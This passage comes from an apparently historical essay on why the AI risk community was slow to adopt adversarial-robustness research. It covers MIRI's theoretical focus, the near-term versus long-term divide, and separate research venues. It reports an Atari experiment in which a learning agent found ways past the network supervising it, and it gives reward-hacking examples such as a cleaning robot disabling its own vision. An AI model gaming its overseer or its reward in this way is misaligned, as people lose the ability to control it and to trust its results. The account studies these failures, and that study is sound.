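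Taylor also kept finding other work more appealing. From September 2016, this included logical induction, the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky, another induction problem, and strategy. Taylor officially led AAMLS but "mostly did other things", and admitted that this had made the official story somewhat misleading.

AAMLS had been attractive partly because outsiders could understand it, which might bring in recruits, money and prestige. Taylor had come to doubt the value of appealing to outsiders, reasoning that people who don't work on alignment are worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so researchers who try to please them will tend to do worse research. Taylor still thought it slightly better for outsiders to understand the work, but no longer planned to choose research for that reason.

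Taylor's account is unusually good evidence about motives, because Taylor wrote it soon after the events and admitted unflattering things. It also limits what anyone can conclude from the failure of AAMLS, because MIRI had announced a year's work by three people, and the one in charge spent most of that time on something else. The problems may well have been as hard as Taylor thought, but they never got the sustained effort MIRI had planned, and Taylor doesn't describe anyone trying to study them by experiment.

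Other researchers made some progress by accepting weaker results than a proof of safety. Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough test of confidence scores addressed much the same problem as ambiguity detection, though someone who wanted such a proof would have seen little progress in it.

### MIRI changes course

In March 2017 Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, predicted how much public progress it would make that year, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* lists these predictions beside the results for earlier years.

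| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related problems | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about agents smarter than oneself | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI counted most AAMLS research under error tolerance and value specification, the only two areas that fell short of predictions in 2016. AAMLS doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since error tolerance had also fallen short in 2015, before the agenda existed, scoring 1 against a prediction of 3.

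MIRI's researchers now thought it moderately more likely that somebody would build general AI by 2035, and therefore more likely that such a system would resemble current machine learning. MIRI began hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. It also started an exploratory research programme that it would keep private until at least late 2017, partly because it feared hastening general AI. By the time of MIRI's July newsletter, LaVictoire and Taylor had left and four new researchers had arrived.

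The private programme became MIRI's main effort and remained so until 2020. MIRI later described this work as engineering-heavy, and Soares wrote in December 2020 that it had largely failed. Outsiders can't check how much of it concerned neural network robustness, so MIRI's published papers may understate its interest in the subject.

Abram Demski, one of the new researchers, wanted to bring the mathematics closer to machine learning. In October 2017, writing personally rather than for MIRI, Demski described robustness as tolerance to errors. A mathematician can treat the errors as the work of an adversary with limited power and try to prove that a method does well against every such adversary.

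One of Demski's examples was limiting the harm from a slightly wrong goal by having the system choose somewhat at random among good actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This would help the cleaning robot whose reward model is badly wrong about one arrangement in 10,000. If the robot picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of all arrangements, the chance of a faulty one is 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.1%. The room will be less tidy than it could be, but the robot will seldom hide rubbish under a towel.

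A commenter pointed out that the guarantee can become worthless over a long series of decisions. Picking from the top tenth of the options makes any single choice at most ten times as likely as picking from all of them would. But if a disaster requires a particular series of 100 choices, the factor of ten can apply to every one of them, making the disaster up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

Demski also saw logical induction as a robustness result, because it prevents any practical betting strategy from exploiting the system's beliefs forever. Demski thought alignment had to move from philosophy to mathematics to working systems, and that MIRI had so far concentrated on the first half of that path. So in 2017, when mainstream research on adversarial examples was growing quickly, at least one MIRI theorist thought robustness was central to alignment and pursued it mainly through theorems.

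### Experiments by people with the same worries

Other people who worried about advanced AI were already experimenting. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in 2017. That July, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) described experiments on Atari games funded by FHI and the Future of Life Institute. Three of the four researchers were at Oxford, and one of them, William Saunders, had been a MIRI fellow the year before, according to *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020).

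Saunders and Sastry asked whether a system that learns by trial and error can learn without causing a single disaster. Ordinarily it can't, because it has to try a harmful action, or a similar one, to find out that the action is harmful. They therefore watched the system play for about four and a half hours, blocked every disastrous move and substituted a safe one. They then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and used it to oversee the rest of the training.

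Atari games contain no real disasters, so the researchers chose some events to count as disasters. These were moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every disaster in both games, while a system without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each.

Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird that runs away from a coyote, and the disaster to prevent was losing a life on the first level. The system had a reason to die there, because dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented nearly all deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the system learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training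 data, and the death rate rose almost to the level of a system with no supervision.

Saunders and colleagues described the system as searching at random for adversarial examples against the Blocker, and cited Goodfellow's work. They had recorded a learner exploiting the errors of the network supervising it, five months before Goodfellow warned about this problem in his talk on alignment. After they spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and then retrained it, the death rate fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

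They also worked out what the supervision costs. The time a person has to spend is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted disaster, and N is the number of disasters the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the system had learned to avoid the disaster, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. With a system like that from the start, the same training would have taken 110 days. The safer a system already is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect examples of what to prevent.

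A theorist could have predicted that a learner would exploit its supervisor, but it took an experiment to find out how it would do so, how long the Blocker would seem reliable first, and what better supervision would require. The early success on Road Runner also supports MIRI's warning about tests.

### What safety researchers said later

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held for FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked whether the safety community had made any big mistakes, nine people mentioned too much reliance on theoretical arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Alex Turner, for example, complained that people had made long, abstract arguments from loose analogies without looking for ways to test them. Four said that the research had been too theoretical, and two of them criticised MIRI's reliance on idealised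 models of agents. Adam Gleave agreed that more evidence was needed but warned against going too far the other way.

Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that when it was doing its most theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Hubinger thought experiments had looked much less promising only three or four years before the interview. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, an online discussion of the interviews, a commenter replied that some experiments could have come much earlier. The commenter said researchers could have attacked Go programs soon after the freely available program Leela Zero came out in 2017, and could have done interpretability research on narrow models.

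Hubinger's defence works for only some topics. Nobody in 2014 could run an experiment on a system that understood its situation well enough to deceive its operators. But researchers could already study adversarial weaknesses in image classifiers. Anyone worried about learned goals could also have studied how a search exploits a learned model, as Saunders and colleagues did three years later.

The interviews are weaker evidence about MIRI than one might think from the numbers. McLean approached several people there, but none was available, so MIRI's critics went largely unanswered. The interviewees were also looking back after large language models had made experiments much more rewarding. McLean doesn't list neglect of mainstream robustness research among the main mistakes, although Gleave and another interviewee, David Krueger, both described robustness as important and unsolved.

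### MIRI and the wider community

The preference for theory explains MIRI's record better than crowding or a belief in self-correcting machines. MIRI's researchers understood in 2016 why adversarial examples mattered but then published almost no work on them, which makes sense if they were looking for problems they could solve with mathematics. Taylor's account directly supports this explanation. The preference for theory doesn't explain everything, since MIRI turned to engineering in 2017 and the mainstream results still didn't become a visible part of its work. By then, secrecy may be an equally good explanation.

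The preference for theory explains much less about the rest of the community than about MIRI. By 2017, people at FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind who shared MIRI's worries were running experiments, and the Future of Life Institute was funding some of those experiments. MIRI may have persuaded newcomers that serious safety research meant mathematics, but Saunders went from a fellowship there to running experiments on Atari games within a year.

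A dislike of experiments also can't explain why the people who did run them chose to work on learning from people rather than adversarial robustness. After a learner defeated their Blocker, Saunders and colleagues listed robustness first among the challenges for their method, yet most of their suggestions for further work were about saving the human supervisor's time.

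## The division between near-term and long-term concerns

By 2015, writers on the dangers of AI were dividing them into near-term and long-term ones. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave short-term research its own section in their priorities document that January. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares introduced MIRI as a group thinking about AI in the long term. "Near-term" usually meant problems that people already had or soon would, such as breaches of privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. "Long-term" meant problems that might come with far more capable machines, above all superintelligence.

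Labels like these could delay adoption by affecting what people read. Nobody can read every paper on machine learning, so someone who works on long-term risks may skip whatever looks near-term. A reader who thought the early papers on adversarial examples were only about self-driving cars could miss that the same attacks might work on a machine's learned goals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on the two labels, called this a major problem because the divide makes it harder for each group to spot relevant work by the other. If this caused the delay, we would expect the AI risk community to have read the research late and adopted it soon after someone explained its long-term importance.

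### Four differences under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected definitions of the two labels and found that they differ in four ways, all matters of degree. The first is capability, which is whether research concerns present AI systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impact, which is whether it concerns immediate or distant effects on society. Research on present systems can also concern distant effects, since a biased algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations. The other two are certainty, which is how well people understand a problem, and extremity, which is how much harm it could do.

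Near-term and long-term issues could be defined by different criteria. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, who defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, with much more advanced AI. Under these definitions, adversarial examples are both a near-term and a long-term issue.

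Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at FHI and Cambridge, wrote about ethics and society and did not discuss adversarial robustness. If their four differences between near-term and long-term concerns are applied to it, one version of a weakness counts as near-term and another version of the same weakness counts as long-term.

| Difference | An altered image makes a driverless car miss a pedestrian | A powerful system exploits errors in its reward model |
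|---|---|---|
| Capability | Present systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impact | Immediate | Perhaps decades away |
| Certainty | Researchers can test the attack now | Small experiments show the mechanism, but the catastrophe is speculative |
| Extremity | A fatal accident | In the worst case, human extinction |

In 2014, the literature on adversarial examples was all about classification mistakes, such as a self-driving car misidentifying an object, so it was reasonable to call it near-term. That became harder to justify after Taylor and colleagues connected adversarial examples to learned goals in 2016.

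Interpretability was even harder to classify as near-term or long-term. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, described a common complaint in machine learning that superintelligence was a distraction from real present-day problems, and interpretability was one of the problems people named. Yet the Future of Life Institute's survey had recommended it for overseeing a superintelligence. In one blog post, a participant in an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety gave interpretability as an example of medium-term work and then listed the lack of it among short-term risks.

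Krakovna considered interpretability and adversarial examples highly relevant in both the near and long term, and wanted more people to study them in current systems while keeping more advanced ones in mind.

### Baum's two factions

Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought the two sides were wasting energy arguing with each other. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) argued that nobody had to choose between long-term and short-term threats, because some actions would address both. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) developed this into a proposal for reconciling "presentists" and "futurists".

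In Baum's account, presentists want to work on actual systems and avoid untestable speculation. Some futurists want to build a machine with human-level general intelligence. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally and most lives are still to come, the most important events are those that could change the whole course of civilisation. To them, Baum wrote, AI that could do so deserves attention and "the rest is trivial detail".

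Someone who accepts the ethical argument for focusing on long-term concerns might well ignore a paper on misread digits. But that argument is only a reason to ignore work that has no bearing on transformative AI. Researchers have to identify that work some other way, and labeling papers "near-term" or "long-term" by the date of their examples is a poor way to do it.

Baum proposed instead dividing people into those who want AI to benefit society and those who pursue it for its intellectual interest. The first group could then promote a norm of caring about social effects, support policies that help at any stage, and do what Baum called "timeless" technical research. Baum's example of such research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

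Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also called the divide a mistake. They described two communities that seemed separate and gave each a reason to read the other's work. Research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could affect the long term, and people with near-term concerns could use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency planning. The point about research directions applies well to robustness, since developers may still train reward models as they do today when systems are much more powerful.

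In 2017, the donor who reviewed AI risk research every year was not convinced by Baum's proposal. The donor replied that people with long-term concerns spent little time arguing against short-term ones, so they had little to give up. Persuading the other side to stop criticising them seemed to the donor about as hard as persuading it to share their concerns.

Labeling work "near-term" can delay its adoption even without open disagreement, because someone who thinks a paper is trivial has no reason to argue with it. In a review for 2018, one influential donor saw little need to support work on self-driving cars, unemployment or bias unless it bore directly on the safety of general AI, and expected private companies to make the cars safe. But the donor also described making present machine learning systems safer as one of two approaches to the long-term problem, and was unsure how to value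 it against reasoning directly about superintelligence. The donor was therefore ruling out certain applications, not technical research on existing systems. A robustness paper that opened with the example of a driverless car could have been placed in either category.

### An attempt to cross it

The main attempt to bridge the division was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in June 2016. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building a machine learning system. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the risk from superintelligent agents, but thought researchers could discuss accidents productively, and often more precisely, without referring to it.

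"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explained all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. If the robot's makers reward it only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking.

Even if the robot has the right objective, people may not have time to check often whether it is meeting it. The robot can't ask them about every object it finds, so it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones from only a few answers. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. The robot can also do harm through inexperience. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop, which is the problem of safe exploration. And what it learned in an office might be dangerous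 in a factory, which is the problem of distributional shift.

A broken vase seems a long way from human extinction, but one of the remedies they considered shows the connection. The robot's makers could penalise

d(sᵢ, s₀)

which is the distance between the present state of the room, sᵢ, and its state at the start, s₀. The robot would then have a reason to leave the vase alone. It would also have a reason to resist every other change, including changes made by people. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This works better, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. A machine that stops people from changing things is close to what Soares and Fallenstein feared, and here it came from a problem about furniture.

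That summer, Baum asked Amodei how the paper related to long-term worries (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Amodei's interest in safety had begun with ordinary failures, such as speech recognisers that worked very well on clear American speech but very badly with other accents or background noise. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He said that many of the risks they described were "instances" of the problems in the paper, particularly side effects and reward hacking, in a system more powerful than humans.

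Amodei called his difference with the people who worried about such systems "tactical". He agreed that extreme scenarios might eventually arise and was glad somebody was thinking about them. But he wanted to work on problems that researchers could test right away, because experiments can show which parts of a suspected problem a system has, and later experiments can build on the results. This was a disagreement about method, much like MIRI's preference for theory, and the two sides could have had it even if they had agreed on when such systems would arrive.

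The two lead authors described *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* differently. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called its five problems long-term research questions that were minor issues at the time. Two months later, Amodei told Baum that the paper focused on shorter-term issues.

Neither label seems to have harmed the paper. Amodei reported that both AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk had received it well, even though many speakers at White House events on AI that year wanted to discuss only short-term concerns. In its review for 2017, the donor welcomed about 95 papers that responded to the paper's call for research. Some may have done little more than cite it, but this is still a fast response for a subject on which the two groups were supposedly deeply divided.

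Adversarial robustness missed out on much of this attention because it was not one of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on security, privacy and fairness, but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. In 2016 most people thought of an adversarial example as something an attacker makes, which made it a security problem. Amodei and colleagues didn't give this as their reason for leaving it out, but it is a likely one. If so, the distinction between accidents and attacks did more to keep adversarial robustness off their list than the distinction between near-term and long-term concerns. Goodfellow's talk the following year undermined the distinction between accidents and attacks too, because a system that maximises reward can produce adversarial examples without an attacker.

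John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, later worked with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini on a new list of research problems, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety." "Unsolved Problems," released in 2021, divides the research into four areas and lists robustness first.

### From ethics and policy to technical research

Most writing on the division concerns ethics and policy, where the two sides can disagree about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the questions of whether people alive today have a special claim on our help and whether the worst-off should come first, which facts alone won't settle. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), examined what they called an "alleged gulf" between the two sides in AI policy and proposed an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measures for different reasons.

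Researchers hardly need to agree on whether near-term or long-term risks matter more to see value in work on adversarial examples. Someone who cares only about the next century and someone who cares only about next year's cars could both want a solution. They are more likely to disagree about the factual question of whether a solution found now would still apply to much later systems.

The workshop participant who had trouble placing interpretability explained their doubts about it with an analogy. New York had more than 100,000 working horses in the 1890s, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it, but cars replaced the horses and brought dangers that nobody had planned for. Similarly, a new kind of AI might make today's safety problems irrelevant, or it might make today's solutions useless even if the problems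 remain. Several colleagues replied that some safety research would survive such a change, and the participant agreed that the most philosophical kind would.

This was a good reason for caution in the 2010s, but its strength depends on how AI develops, and the passage of time is only a rough guide to that. The most capable systems are still deep networks, so choosing to research their weaknesses has turned out well so far.

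A broader definition of AI safety may not be enough to end the division between near-term and long-term concerns. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased decisions to catastrophes. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members are expected to read, who works with whom and who counts as an expert. They think that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but that these researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

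Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case that the boundaries of AI safety matter, but the work they describe as marginal is about social harms. They list adversarial robustness as part of AI safety without needing to argue for it. A broader definition of the field in 2014 would have included the first papers on adversarial examples, but also thousands of others, and people would still have needed a reason to read the adversarial examples papers first.

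### A cause or a name?

The disagreements described as near-term versus long-term mostly had other causes. People in the AI risk community read about adversarial examples fairly early, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. They also experimented on existing systems when they liked the problem. The simulated robot that learned a backflip was no more advanced than an image classifier, and Saunders and colleagues used Atari games. The four tests that Soares and Fallenstein used to choose topics in 2014 did not depend on when a problem would arise.

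Harding and Kirk-Giannini were still objecting to a version of the division between near-term and long-term concerns in 2025, years after the AI risk community had taken up adversarial robustness. If the division had been a strong barrier to this research, it should have weakened before the research could spread.

The division may have had a smaller effect on funding. Krakovna wrote in 2018 that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk would be unlikely to fund safety work that didn't generalise to advanced systems. Research on adversarial examples could meet that criterion. But a robustness researcher who had only described the work as a way to make cars safer might not have known to apply, and a donor who read only the summary might not have seen the connection.

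## Separate venues, readers and social circles

Machine learning researchers and the AI risk community mostly published in different places and spent their time with different people, so people in the risk community may not have come across the work on adversarial examples. This could have delayed adoption even if all of them would have found the work important, rather than dismissing it as near-term, once they read it.

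### Where the two groups published

Machine learning researchers present most of their important work at conferences rather than in journals. The main general ones are ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018). Szegedy and colleagues presented the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks at ICLR, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented theirs there a year later. By 2016, researchers were also presenting attacks on deep networks at computer security conferences. Most of these papers were free online months before the conference, but people who attended also learned which results their colleagues doubted and what those colleagues planned to try next.

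MIRI released many of its results as technical reports on its website. Its researchers also discussed ideas on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and from 2015 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site that MIRI set up for technical posts. MIRI also invited selected mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops of several days on its problems. Christiano posted proposals on a blog. Papers were only one way that ideas spread through the community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* discusses them alongside web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions.

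The venues overlapped somewhat. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, kept an *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* that gives the venue of most entries. It lists work by MIRI's staff from AAAI, IJCAI and UAI, three established AI conferences, and from a small annual conference on artificial general intelligence, but none from NIPS, ICML or ICLR.

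### Seeing a paper, judging it and getting credit

People often learn about research from friends and colleagues. Suppose that everyone who has read a certain paper has a 10% chance each year of mentioning it to any one friend. Someone with 20 friends who have read it has an 88% chance of hearing about it within a year, because

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Someone with only one such friend has a 10% chance, and it takes seven years for the chance to pass 50%. The numbers are made up, but they show how a few friendships could bring an idea into a community early without spreading it quickly to everyone.

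A reader outside a field may also be unable to tell whether a paper is good. Carlini later showed that a defence against adversarial examples can look perfect because the attack used to test it is faulty. Someone who regularly attacks networks would be suspicious of a perfect score, but a mathematician might not be. Conference acceptance is only a rough guide to quality. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS had two committees review some of the same papers, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Machine learning reviewers, in turn, had trouble judging the risk community's writing, since they had little experience with arguments about superintelligence that came without experiments.

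The two groups also gave credit for different things. A doctoral student who improved a defence could publish it at ICLR, which would help them get a job. A MIRI researcher depended more on colleagues and donors, who wanted to know what the work had to do with superintelligence. Taylor came to doubt that researchers should choose topics because outsiders would understand them. A clever LessWrong post about how a machine might exploit its reward could earn its writer a reputation in the risk community but would do little for an academic career.

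Even the community's records of its own research could omit useful work by other people. At the end of 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. They classified more than 1,500 papers and posts and included about 930. A work had to be both motivated by the safety of transformative AI and informative about it. That rule is sensible for measuring what safety organisations produce, but anyone who used the database as a reading list could miss a relevant paper because its writers had image search or driverless cars in mind.

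### A reading list for newcomers

CHAI sorted the recommendations on its reading list into 14 categories and rated each one from 1 (highest priority) to 5. The newest entries in the surviving copy date from 2016, so it is roughly what CHAI told newcomers to read at the start of 2017.

The first paper on adversarial examples has the top rating and appears under robustness, alongside *Concrete Problems*, MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda and a survey of safe reinforcement learning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's paper has the second-highest rating, as does a 2016 paper by Alex Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio on photographed adversarial examples. Under transparency, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's method for visualising image classifiers is also rated 1.

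CHAI gave the same top rating to most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, MIRI's paper on logical induction and several of Christiano's blog posts. A student who read only the top-rated entries would have learned about both the risk community's arguments and the mainstream experiments. So about three years after researchers discovered adversarial examples in deep networks, at least one part of the community was telling its recruits to read about them first.

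The list has a category for cybersecurity, with a paragraph on why understanding attackers matters, but its entries are only marked as forthcoming. The security researchers who had spent years studying attacks on spam filters and similar systems were therefore missing from the category where they belonged.

CHAI also listed papers on adversarial examples only under robustness, which it illustrated with dangers such as car crashes and stock market crashes. A separate category, reward engineering, covered machines that find unwanted ways to get a high reward. Taylor and colleagues had already connected adversarial examples to this problem in the MIRI agenda, but a student could have read everything under reward engineering without learning of the connection.

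A recommendation also doesn't show that anyone read the paper. The list has well over 100 entries, and the top-rated ones include 12 chapters of a deep learning textbook and a reinforcement learning textbook. CHAI was also probably better informed about machine learning than most of the community. Several of its researchers already worked on machine learning at the university it was part of, and Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published their work on learning human preferences at NIPS in 2016.

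### Hendrycks's complaint

Dan Hendrycks, who had studied robustness since 2016 and cared about existential risk, thought the safety community was partly to blame for its isolation. In 2021, he discussed the motives behind *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He argued that solving the paper's problems would take thousands of researchers, so the main discussions could not stay inside the small effective altruism community. He wanted more than a third of all machine learning researchers to work on safety.

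Hendrycks argued that the alignment community would not grow if its members ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose work was useful in both the near and the long term, such as work on adversaries. Hendrycks accused the community of "textbook territorialism" and urged it to welcome excellent researchers who did not post on internet forums or consider themselves effective altruists.

Hendrycks also thought that safety researchers should look beyond reinforcement learning. Most machine learning researchers worked on text or images and did not use reinforcement learning, so they would find safety work unfamiliar if it framed every problem that way. He believed that many safety problems were easier to study with text or images than in simple grid worlds or robot simulations.

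Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper for the wider field. They avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at existential risk. Hendrycks hoped to attract researchers with interesting problems and the prospect of prestige rather than philosophical arguments about alignment.

In a 2022 post for effective altruists, Hendrycks and a co-author went through many of the same problems and explained how each one bore on existential risk. They wrote that honest AI, which aims to build models that state only what they believe, was well known in the safety community, and that adversarial robustness was well known among machine learning researchers. So more than eight years after the first paper, someone who knew both groups still associated robustness mainly with mainstream machine learning.

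Hendrycks had spent years on robustness and was promoting a research programme, so Hendrycks stood to gain if the safety community valued such work more. The newsletter comments don't name anyone who sneered or describe an occasion when it happened. Still, the complaint insulted the safety newsletter's readers, whom Hendrycks was trying to recruit, which makes it somewhat more believable. The complaint is much better evidence about 2021 than about 2014. Some of what Hendrycks took for scorn may also have been a considered judgement that other problems mattered more.

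### Counting papers and collaborators

For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for research published between 1985 and 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. The number of papers rose markedly from 2015. Interpretability contributed most to the growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. Juric and colleagues attributed most of this growth to near-term uses of AI in areas such as transport and medicine.

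Reward hacking and interruptibility (building systems that people can safely stop) got much less attention. Juric and colleagues regarded both as longer-term topics and suggested that some organisations might be working on them without publishing. MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private. Other people published only on blogs, where some of the useful ideas were in the comments. Juric and colleagues warned that this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

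In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, researchers who had reviewed the peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023 reported that only a very small fraction of it dealt explicitly with extinction. Their figures suggest that people would get very different impressions of the field depending on where they looked. Someone who read only journals and conference papers could easily have concluded that hardly anyone was worried about extinction. The figures do not measure separation, because the researchers didn't track who cited whom.

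A more direct measurement comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. By ethics they meant research on such matters as fairness and accountability. They then looked for homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They measured it as the share of ties between co-authors that join two people in the same camp:

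H = (S + E) / (S + E + X)

Roytburg and Miller's percentages imply that for every 100 co-authorship ties between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, there were about 277 between two safety researchers and 214 between two ethics researchers. About 491 of every 591 ties, or 83.1%, were therefore within one camp. If the camps were the same size and people chose their co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%.

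Part of this result follows from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified researchers by the topics of their papers, so writing a paper together made two people more likely to be placed in the same camp. Other evidence also showed a divide, though a less dramatic one. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random.

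The bigger problem is that the study compares safety with ethics. Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety, so an academic who attacks image classifiers and a former MIRI researcher could both belong to the safety camp. The study also begins in 2020, after most of the delay, and leaves out preprints and forum posts. It therefore can't show how far apart the AI risk community and robustness researchers were in 2015. Nine of the twelve conferences were general AI or language research conferences, though, so the results do show that sharing a venue isn't enough to bring people together.

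### The case for staying apart

Some members of the community thought they were better off outside academia. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that the early community relied on independent researchers and organisations like MIRI because it thought academia wasn't ready to create a new field. It argues that this approach had become a mistake because writing for peer review forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems.

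Several commenters disagreed. One expected academia to take perhaps 100 years to solve alignment, when the world needed an answer in ten, and thought the need to publish pushed academics towards problems they could finish quickly with existing systems. Another pointed out that Chris Olah and collaborators at companies had made much of the progress in working out the internal mechanisms of networks. The post's writer replied that academics had produced some of the best-known general methods for explaining a model's decisions. One commenter proposed that the community define the problems and academics solve them. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had given vision researchers a clear target in this way, and the network that made deep learning famous was built to meet it.

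These are reasonable arguments for doing research outside universities but much weaker ones for not reading university research, and the first stage of adoption required only reading. Posting online is also faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

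That article, from around the end of 2025, describes a community that was much larger but still fairly closed. Many alignment researchers published first on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site. To join the Alignment Forum, a person had to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment was not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor, had asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy.

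According to Transformer, some language researchers were frustrated that newcomers to interpretability engaged little with the established conferences and so tended to rediscover existing methods, much as Juric and colleagues had feared. Transformer also raised concerns about groupthink, although McLean had found safety experts more divided than outsiders might expect. Transformer is itself tied to the community through its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Transformer's evidence concerns a period when the community had already adopted robustness research, so insularity evidently did not prevent that adoption.

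### Evidence of contact

Some of the people involved had known each other for years. When MIRI announced its machine learning programme in May 2016, Taylor, a MIRI researcher, thanked Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for "valuable discussion". A month later, those three published *Concrete Problems* with Christiano and two others, and thanked Taylor. CHAI's list includes a blog post that Taylor wrote the same year with Olah, one of the best-known people in interpretability, about getting a machine to pursue a goal while ignoring some of the effects of its actions. MIRI was then deciding how to approach machine learning.

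The AI risk community also had ties to the researchers who knew most about adversarial examples, as the thanks to Goodfellow in *Concrete Problems* and his 2017 talk show. These ties later grew more numerous. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes members of the AI safety community as spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the choices of MIRI's leading researchers after 2015. Separation better explains why interest spread so slowly beyond them. The acknowledgements and joint blog posts are evidence about perhaps a dozen people. A new recruit who mostly read LessWrong, or a donor who read summaries of MIRI's work, might not have known any of them.

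But separation doesn't explain why robustness took longer than other topics. Machine learning conferences also covered learning from people and interpretability, and the community had contacts in all three areas. Robustness may have taken longer because the recorded early contact was mostly conversations, citations and talks, with little joint work. On learning from people, Christiano ran experiments on human preferences with colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Russell's group at Berkeley included people who had taught robots from demonstrations for years. People can learn what an adversarial example is in one conversation, but learning to build a defence and test it properly takes months of practice, usually alongside someone who already knows how.

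## Mainstream researchers' dismissal of existential risk

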